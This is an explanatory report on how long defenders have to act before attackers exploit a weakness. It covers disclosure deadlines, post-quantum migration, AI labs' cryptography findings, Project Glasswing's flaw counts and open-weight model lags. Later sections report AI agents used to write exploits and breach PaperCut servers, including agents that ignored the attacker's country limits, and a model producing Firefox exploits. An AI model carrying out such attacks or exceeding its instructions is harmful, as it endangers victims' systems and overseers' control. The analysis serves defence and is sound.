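At first the change gives the faster maker 13 more days of secrecy than before. By 2028, though, a maker that still needed 47 days to patch a flaw would see the details published 17 days before its patch was ready, and for one that needed 83 days the gap would be 53 days. Project Zero hopes the threat of publication will make both of them patch faster.

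Software makers warned Project Zero that imposing the short deadline immediately would give attackers details of unfixed flaws while the makers were still learning to work faster. Makers might also put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from others, or decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich accepts that secrecy still has some short-term value, which is why the deadline falls in steps.

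Some people are uneasy that Google sets deadlines for everyone, including its competitors. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about this, partly because Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products, though Project Zero applies its deadlines to Google's own products too. Announcing that a product has a flaw also looks riskier after Madhavapeddy's experience, although a product's name is a much vaguer hint than the one he gave his agents.

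A 30-day deadline pressures makers to write patches faster, but hospitals like those WannaCry hit would still have to install them. Silvanovich therefore urges makers to roll out updates faster and to prepare other ways of protecting users. A maker might, for example, switch off the faulty part of a program until the patch is ready. Project Zero still allows occasional exceptions for hardware flaws, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that became public in January 2018.

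## Replacing encryption before it is broken, 1994–2026

Replacing an encryption method usually takes much longer than patching a single program, because both ends of every connection must support the new method before anyone can turn off the old one. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have been trying to replace most of the public-key encryption in use before anyone builds a quantum computer capable of breaking it.

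### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA encryption by factoring large numbers. Such a computer would do a few kinds of calculation far faster than any ordinary machine. One of these is finding how often a sequence repeats, which is enough to factor a number.

The number 2773, from the small RSA example of 1978, shows why. Keep doubling, starting from 1, and after each step keep only the remainder from dividing by 2773. The remainders return to 1 after 1,334 steps. Halfway through that cycle, the remainder is 471:

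$$2^{1334} \bmod 2773 = 1 \qquad\qquad 2^{667} \bmod 2773 = 471$$

The numbers on either side of 471 reveal the secret primes, since 470 is 10 × 47, 472 is 8 × 59, and 47 × 59 is 2773. (Some starting numbers don't work, but a few tries are usually enough.) With a key of 2,048 bits, an ordinary computer would never reach the end of the cycle. A quantum computer could work on all the steps together and make the wrong answers largely cancel out, so that the result reveals the cycle's length.

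A variant of Shor's algorithm breaks both Diffie-Hellman key exchange and elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer kind of public-key system with shorter keys. Ciphers in which both sides share a key, like the successors to DES, are much less vulnerable.

Governments were slow to respond. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin, recounts that in 2005 the NSA was still urging people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 the agency told anyone who had not done so to save their money and prepare for quantum-resistant methods instead, though no standard for these existed yet. NIST asked for proposals in December 2016, received 82, and published its first three standards in August 2024, 30 years after Shor's discovery. The two most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital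 signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

NIST's long public contest also exposed weak candidates. One of them, SIKE, had attractively short keys, and nobody had broken its basic design in 11 years of study. In July 2022 NIST advanced it and three other candidates to a further round. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that found a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack needed no quantum computer and relied partly on a theorem published in 1997.

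SIKE's failure is a reason to be careful about replacing old methods with new ones. Many engineers therefore use a *hybrid*, which combines a post-quantum method with an older one so that an attacker has to break both.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether there is still time to switch. Data are at risk if

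$$x + y > z$$

where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the migration will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old method.

Suppose a hospital decides in December 2026 to replace its encryption. Its records must stay secret for 25 years, the migration will take eight, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption 15 years after the decision. The records are at risk because 25 + 8 is more than 15. The hospital will send its last record under the old encryption in 2034 and needs it to stay secret until 2059, but the attacker can read it from 2041.

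Even switching overnight would not solve the problem, because a record sent today must stay secret until 2051, and an attacker who copies the encrypted message now can keep it until 2041. To be safe, the hospital would have had to finish its migration by 2016 (2041 − 25), the year NIST asked for proposals. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that both ends of a connection can upgrade next year, but whoever recorded today's traffic will still have a copy. *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

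Recorded traffic therefore shortens the usable lead by the whole period of secrecy:

$$15 - 8 - 25 = -18 \text{ years}$$

The usable lead is longer for the signatures on the hospital's software updates. A computer checks a signature when it installs the update, so a forger gains little from having recorded an old one. With *x* at roughly zero, the usable lead is 15 − 8, or seven years.

Spy agencies need the most lead time to replace encryption. Bellovin writes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes the agency as saying that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems. The two periods add up to 95 years or more, about twice RSA's age of 48 years.

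Mosca's test is hard to apply because nobody knows *z*. Most forecasts of *z* have been about quantum computers, but a mathematician with a better method could also break a code, as happened with SIKE.

### MD5, Flame and SHA-1

Past replacements suggest that *y* is usually large, even when the danger is public. The best-documented cases involve hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Computers sign this fingerprint instead of the whole file. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a *collision*. If someone can create a collision between a harmless file and a harmful one, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

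Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, published the hash function MD5 in 1992. In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its central component, and in 2004 a Chinese team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced collisions in the full version. In 2008 researchers used 200 PlayStation consoles and MD5 collisions to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website.

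In May 2012 security companies reported finding Flame, a spying program, on computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries. It spread within a network by posing as a Windows update with a genuine-looking Microsoft signature. One part of Microsoft's licensing system still signed certificates with MD5, and Flame's makers had used an MD5 collision to turn such a certificate into one that could sign programs. Microsoft revoked the certificates within a week.

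The forged certificate seems to date from February 2010. Microsoft had about six years between the collisions of 2004 and the attack, but took eight to remove this use of MD5, so the usable lead was about −2 years. Counting from Dobbertin's warning adds eight years to both periods, so the lead is the same. Publishing the collisions may not have helped the attackers much. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens found that they had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack, so they probably had skilled cryptographers.

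The replacement of SHA-1, an NSA design from 1995, went better.

| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First serious published weakness | 1996 | 2005 |
| First published collision | 2004 | February 2017 |
| State of the replacement at that point | hardly begun | major browsers had just stopped accepting it |
| Known harmful use | Flame | none widely documented |

Websites took 12 years to migrate away from SHA-1, finishing only weeks before researchers in Amsterdam and at Google published a collision. The migration succeeded largely because a few browser makers could force every website to change by refusing SHA-1 certificates. Elsewhere it took longer, and in 2022 NIST gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1 altogether.

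Flame also shows that a migration isn't complete until systems stop accepting the old method. Microsoft had better hash functions by 2010, but Windows still trusted a certificate that relied on the old one. Hurst argues that the same applies to post-quantum signatures, because a computer that accepts both old and new certificates is still exposed if an attacker can forge the old kind. He also doubts that official deadlines do much by themselves. American agencies had until December 2009 to start signing their internet address records, and nearly 17 years later NIST still finds unsigned federal domains.

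### Two factoring records in sixteen days

In September 2026 AI coding agents helped two engineers break the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with its agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one on 19 September with Claude.

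The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, but discovered no new mathematics. The engineers used machines that would otherwise have been idle. Weis concluded that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Most websites that use RSA have keys of at least 2,048 bits, which are vastly harder to factor, so the records mainly endangered old equipment that nobody had updated. But they showed that the cost of a known attack can fall quickly when AI does the engineering.

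That month, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned of the larger danger that AI might find new mathematics that breaks public-key encryption.

### The December announcements

On 30 November Anthropic published research, done with unreleased Claude models, on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It described a quantum attack faster than any previously known, though Bellovin jokes that using it would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic was nevertheless "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

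Two days later the NSA told the operators and suppliers of American national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other government offices, the NSA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

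On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the warning was not about the lattice research, although many people had assumed it was. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but NIST's post-quantum standards did not have them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

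The companies did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders also don't know whether the attacks break any algorithm completely or only weaken it.

The two companies moved up their own migrations by several years. Their new date is well ahead of most others, which come from Otto and Hurst:

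| Who | Deadline for post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | first half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030 (2035 until an order issued in 2026) |
| British organisations with critical systems or valuable data | 1 January 2031, for the most important work |

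NIST said on 3 December that it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring the older standards.

### How much time early discovery gives

Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' ability to break codes because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They add that "American labs are not the only research labs", so someone else would probably find the weaknesses anyway. Both claims are plausible, but if the second is right, defenders may have less time than the first implies. Two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third with comparable models could too. How soon that happens depends partly on how far behind rival models are.

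Suppose a hostile government finds the same weaknesses in December 2027, a year after the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI will by then have been safe for about six months, if they meet their deadline. Federal agencies that finish at the end of 2030 will have needed four years, so their usable lead will be

$$1 - 4 = -3 \text{ years}$$

The defenders' one advantage is that NIST had finished the replacements two years before the discovery, and some browsers and websites already used them. A programme meant to protect against quantum computers turned out to be useful against mathematics done by AI. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told Nolan (2026) in *‘This isn’t over’* that historians may say the world was really preparing for "post-AI cryptography".

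Finding weaknesses early does not protect traffic that someone has already recorded. If the weaknesses affect how computers agree on keys, an attacker who learns to exploit them will be able to read those recordings. Migrating to new encryption faster only reduces how much more vulnerable traffic can be recorded.

### The argument over withholding

Prince thinks such results are too sensitive to publish immediately and that their finders should first share them with the organisations that most need to prepare. The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also supports withholding details while experts assess a discovery and prepare defences. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. Prince and Goldwasser both have a commercial interest in the subject, since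 Cloudflare sells internet security and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Their case for temporary secrecy is still strong, because publishing the attack now would give it to everyone before most systems could switch.

IBM had protected DES users without telling them. The AI companies could not do the same, because millions of organisations have to replace their own encryption, and few would hurry unless they were told that something was wrong.

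*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the drawbacks of telling the public so little. The experts who knew the details had promised to keep quiet, as Soghoian understood it, so the public had to rely on rumours. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve signatures to prove ownership, fell by as much as 14 per cent on 3 December. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the migration, which would cost more and could knock important systems offline. British officials tried to prevent this by recommending a "measured approach" for most users. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that the experts consulted saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also advised businesses to move quickly.

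It is also unclear how much the secrecy hides. In its advisory, the NSA asked operators to look for the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the internet, but not for larger curves or RSA. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), written the same day by a maintainer of widely used encryption software, concluded from this that the 256-bit curves were probably "broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Bellovin read the advisory in much the same way. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had recommended larger curves and long RSA keys for years and would have listed the 256-bit curves anyway.

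Hurst's objection is good, and nothing the companies published settles the matter. But a hostile government can read the advisory as closely as Valsorda did. If Valsorda is right, that government now knows that an attack exists and where its mathematicians and AI models should search for it. Madhavapeddy's AI agents exploited a software flaw with little more information than that, though new mathematics is presumably much harder to rediscover.

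Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to read other people's messages. There is no public evidence that it did. If it did, its secrecy deprived everyone else of years in which they could have migrated without rushing.

People who report software flaws normally set a date for publishing the details, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced one. Project Zero's 90 days would be far too short for replacing elliptic curves across the internet. Without any date, however, outside cryptographers cannot tell when they will be able to check the findings, and slow organisations have no deadline to meet.

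## AI models given to defenders first, 2019–2026

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of a discovery. AI companies have also withheld whole models, to give others time to prepare for what the models could do. An early case was GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

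By August two outside researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own model of the same size. The diffusion lag was therefore about six months, three months shorter than the delay OpenAI had chosen. Defenders had little to do in that time. A few universities studied how to recognise machine-written text, but nobody had a list of faults to repair before the full model came out.

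### Who received Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing*, the launch announcement of 7 April, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

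Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), on 2 June the company began adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

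Anthropic delayed the general release so that partners could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model, and so that it could develop safeguards that would let it release such models to everyone. It expected the fixes to be hard to finish in time, since defending the world's software "might take years" while AI would advance substantially within months. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards.

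The second job, developing safeguards, went faster, at least in Anthropic's judgment. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had safeguards strong enough for a public release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The release came nine weeks after defenders first got access to a model of that class.

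The hacking abilities stayed restricted. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security professionals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested these levels with 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked every task at the first request for ordinary users, but blocked none for people with permission to attack systems as a test. Defenders' lead therefore depended less on when Anthropic released its model than on how soon an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove, could do the same things.

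### Many flaws and few patches

Partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model.

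Anthropic had also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers. These flaws had to go through several stages before anyone was safer:

| Open-source flaws thought to be serious, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude suspected | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Proved to be real | 1,587 |
| Proved to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
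| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 14 per cent of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Up to 175 of those flaws had been sent unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Across all levels of severity, the share patched was about 6 per cent. In the post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the programmer Coopersmith (2026) quotes Anthropic's count for the same day as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched.

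Checking each flaw took up much of the time before it was reported. Someone had to reproduce it, judge how serious it was, make sure no fix existed, and write to the maintainers. The maintainers were already receiving many worthless reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic said the number of patches was also low because most of the flaws were still early in the 90 days it allows before publishing, and because it had probably missed some patches that maintainers released without saying what they fixed.

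Companies that fixed their own code were much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on a weaker model than Mythos, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these customers did not have to wait for volunteers or go through a disclosure process. Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were, so they may also have been easier to fix.

### Counting the fixes in November

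Most outsiders judged the project by its open-source results because those were public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, used figures that Anthropic had published on 2 November. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic's public list marked only 217 as fixed, a rate of about 0.6 per cent, which Garrity called "a staggering failure".

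Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated the same day, gives a different impression. It showed that 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects, or about 12 per cent, had been patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article comparing the two accounts, accepted Garrity's individual numbers but disputed his interpretation of them.

Part of the disagreement is about what the 37,966 are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as all the crashes and possible flaws that Claude suggested, before anyone checked them. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Maintainers could not have patched most of the rest, because nobody had told them about those. The 0.6 per cent fairly measures the share of Claude's suggestions that had led to a recorded fix, but it greatly understates how often maintainers fixed what was reported to them.

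The two counts also differ in what they treat as a fix. The 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers had released a fix, whether or not they had answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the detailed list. The counts already differed in September, when Garrity (2026) noted the mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and suspected careless record-keeping.

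| | Early September | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "fixed" in the list | 202 | 217 | 15 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | 208 |

Garrity's claim that fixes had nearly stopped therefore depends on using the first row. The second row shows nearly four patches a day, which is progress but far too slow for thousands of reports.

Anthropic's largest total covers different software. In October it said that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own open-source scanning had found another 5,500 by October. It rated more than 33,000 of all these as serious, and thought the true effect was at least five times larger because only some partners had answered its survey. A company such as Microsoft or Cisco can find and patch a flaw in its own product without telling anyone, so these fixes do not appear in either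 row of the table. The October figures are good evidence that partners found an enormous number of flaws, but they do not include how many of the 129,000 had been patched, so they cannot be used to judge how quickly users became safer.

Garrity's complaint about the burden on volunteers is stronger than his count of fixes. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, of the first 34 Stenberg examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic had meanwhile begun offering projects a scanner whose results they check themselves, and had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked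 for everything. These steps removed the queue for human reviewers by moving their work to the maintainers.

Both critics have a commercial interest in the subject. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and KIberblick's publisher runs an AI flaw-finding service that checks each finding before reporting it. The publisher says projects have fixed 80 per cent of the service's 120 findings. That suggests careful reporting gets better results, though a small programme can choose its targets and has no backlog.

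Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But the low number could mean either that the flaws were useless to attackers or that defenders patched them in time. The count also excludes unpublished flaws still waiting in Anthropic's queue, which attackers with a similar model might find for themselves.

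### How far behind open-weight models are

The diffusion lag is the time it takes attackers to get a similar model. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an adaptation buffer. Several groups measured it in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that had done equally well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its July results.

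AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. AISI also ran longer exercises, in which a model had to break into a simulated company network by itself. The main one had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as a model from November 2025, nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI, the equivalent body in the US government, agreed that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of a leading model from February.

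The long exercises are closer to a real attack, but AISI trusted them less because it had fewer of them. They also had no defenders trying to stop the intruder. One full run cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

AISI warned that its result did not show how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, which had made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Within weeks, on 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai, a maker of open-weight models, had adopted a staged release like Anthropic's, though a much shorter one.

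The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many security tests into one index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of that spring. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list scores of 157 for a March model, 160 for GLM-5.3, and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

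In December the AI researcher and author Raschka (2026) compared the general ability of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. The leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

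Much of the apparent conflict between the other studies comes from measuring the lag to different dates, as Raschka's two figures for one model illustrate. AISI counted from one release to the next, whereas Epoch counted up to the day of its comparison. GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August. Counted to that release, the model's lag is about four and a half to five and a half months, which is within AISI's range.

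| Who measured | Ability | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | hacking, short tasks | open model's release | 4 months |
| AISI, July | hacking, long exercises | open model's release | nearly 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | hacking | day of comparison | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | general | open model's release | 64 days |
| Raschka, December | general | day of comparison | 93 days |

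The lags measured for general ability are shorter partly because Raschka counted only public models. He would not have measured a lag for Mythos Preview from April, although Anthropic's partners were already using it then. Companies may also have better models that they haven't shown to anyone. The lag is longer for a defender with early access than for the public, which is the purpose of a programme like Glasswing.

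These results came near the early end of what people could have expected in spring. AISI's old gap of six to ten months would have put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. Anthropic's June forecast, which covered all AI companies, ran from December 2026 to June 2027. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an average lag of four months in general ability, which would have meant August. GLM-5.3 arrived that month and scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. OpenAI, at least, had certainly passed Mythos Preview by October, since its GPT-6 Astra scored 171.

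### Six versions of Firefox

Epoch then tested whether GLM-5.3 could do damage outside a benchmark. Firefox is open source, so its patch gap runs from when a fix appears in the public code to the next release. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) acted as an attacker with little skill or money would. For each Firefox version, they gave the model only information that was public when that version came out, and up to 48 hours to find a way to break in.

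GLM-5.3 exploited all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, each time producing a web page that could read files from any visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment and running preliminary trials, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably have paid more than $1,000 for the first success. None of the companies through which the researchers used the model blocked them.

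A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no working attack. The researchers did not take this as strong evidence that Chrome was safe, because better instructions or a newer model might have succeeded. To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the one it had learned of from a fix. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October version. This should make later attacks of this kind harder.

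Firefox now receives updates every week. If the patch gap is seven days and an attacker needs two days to exploit a fix, the usable lead is

$$2 - 7 = -5 \text{ days}$$

Defenders who use AI to find more flaws also publish more fixes, and each fix gives attackers a hint about the flaw it repairs. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until an update is ready. Mozilla can reduce the risk this way, but it is easier for a browser maker with paid staff than for a project whose volunteers do all their work in public. Ament and colleagues expect the problem to spread to programs whose code is not public, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what has been fixed in Windows.

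The experiment did not show how many people such an attack would hurt. A criminal would also have to get Firefox users to visit the page and use the stolen files before anyone noticed. Nobody reported a real attack that copied the method.

### PaperCut and October

Criminals were using AI agents against real organisations by then. *Agents Gone Wild*, a report by GreyNoise, a company that watches for attacks with its own network of sensors, describes a campaign on 31 August 2026 against PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. The attacker, who probably spoke Russian, used AI to write and test exploits for two flaws and then to break into PaperCut servers. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers in 48 countries.

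*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) gives more of GreyNoise's findings. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real break-in in less than four hours. Once the agents were running, they entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They stole passwords or similar credentials from 280 victims but gained control of the whole network at only 12 of the 395. More than half the victims were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than to the attacker's choice of targets.

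After a person set them up, the agents did most of the work, though they did not reliably follow instructions. The attacker had put 28 countries off limits, mainly former Soviet ones, but the agents broke into organisations in several of those countries, including Russia.

PaperCut's maker confirmed in late August that attackers were using both flaws and released emergency patches, apparently a few days before the campaign. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model with a freely available OpenAI coding tool. GreyNoise does not credit them with discovering the flaws, and AI instead made the attack faster and larger. The campaign therefore differed from the attack that Glasswing's founders had feared, in which a powerful model finds flaws that nobody knew about. Because it worked with models weaker than Mythos Preview, a defensive lead measured from Mythos could not have covered it.

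In October, researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab. Some people called the month "Black October". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) as the moment when AI's risks to security "started to materialize". On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

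AI's part in these events is much less clear than in the PaperCut campaign. A burst of disclosures means more people are finding flaws, and many of them are defenders using the same models. Lambert points out that criminals were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before AI could help. The disclosures are reasonable evidence that AI has helped people find more flaws, but weak evidence that it has led to more successful attacks.

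Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He considered GLM-5.3 about as capable, and little had changed more than a month after its release. After October he became less sure and thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word, but he still expected an expensive period of repairs rather than a disaster.

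One weakness in his comparison is that GLM-5.3 came out after Glasswing's partners had spent almost five months finding flaws and patching at least some of them. Its effect in September is weak evidence of what an equally capable model would have done in April, when Firefox alone still had hundreds of flaws that Mozilla later fixed. One quiet month is also limited evidence, because criminals may need longer to adopt a new tool. Still, some people warned in April of immediate chaos, and none had occurred by the end of October.

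### Glasswing's usable lead

Glasswing gave defenders a lead of about 143 days, if counted from 7 April to about 28 August, when Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 ended. GLM-5.3 was slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, so attackers may not have been able to carry out some attacks until later. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview, the lead was 211 days.

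Mozilla shows what a maker that fixes its own code could do with this time. It had dealt with its 271 flaws by 22 May at the latest, 45 days after the launch:

$$143 - 45 = 98 \text{ days}$$

If Mozilla received the model before 7 April, its lead and its deployment time both grow by the same amount, so the result does not change. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably had the fixes long before GLM-5.3 existed. The margin is smaller when customers must install a patch themselves. Some organisations had not installed the WannaCry patch after 105 days. If a company were as fast as Mozilla but its customer took 105 days to install the patch, the result would be 143 − 45 − 105 = −7 days.

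Mozilla is a favourable example because it has skilled staff and published its success. Other partners' 129,000 flaws may have taken much longer, but those partners have not released the dates needed to check.

For a volunteer-run project, the answer depends on how long a flaw waits for attention. A maintainer who received a report on the first day and took the average two weeks to patch it would have had 129 days left. Few projects were in that position, because Anthropic needed months to check and report what Claude had found. Between 22 May and 2 November the number of patched flaws rose from 97 to 629, or about 3.2 a day. At that pace, the 4,458 reported flaws that were still open would take another 1,374 days. Adding the 209 days since the launch gives a usable lead for the whole list of

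$$143 - (209 + 1{,}374) = -1{,}440 \text{ days}$$

or almost −4 years. This is too pessimistic, since many of the reports were recent and some, like most of those that Stenberg examined, will need no security fix. If only half of the 5,087 needed one, the same calculation would give −656 days. Using the longer lead of 211 days would add about two months to either figure and leave both far below zero.

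More money and better tools could speed up patching. In August, Anthropic put $35 million in credits towards helping maintainers, according to SecurityWeek, and many partners already use Mythos to write their patches. But a volunteer still has to read each patch and decide whether to trust it, which was already the slow step.

These flaws also affect the firms, because their products contain code from the same volunteer projects. A company that had fixed all its own code by May could still be selling software in November that contained one of the 4,458 open flaws.

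## What made the gaps long or short

Mozilla made good use of its early access to Mythos Preview, but many volunteer projects had barely started patching when open-weight models caught up. Other gaps varied far more, from 25 years in the attackers' favour to more than 65 years in the defenders'.

In the table, "open" means nobody had documented the harmful use by December 2026. For discovery leads and diffusion lags, the two dates are the start and end of the gap. "Public warning" means both sides learned of a weakness at the same time, and the gap lasted from then until someone exploited it.

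| Case | Protective date | Harmful date | Lead | Kind | Deployment time | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox inoculation | 1721 | 1763 | 42 years | application | unfinished after 42 years | siege of Fort Pitt |
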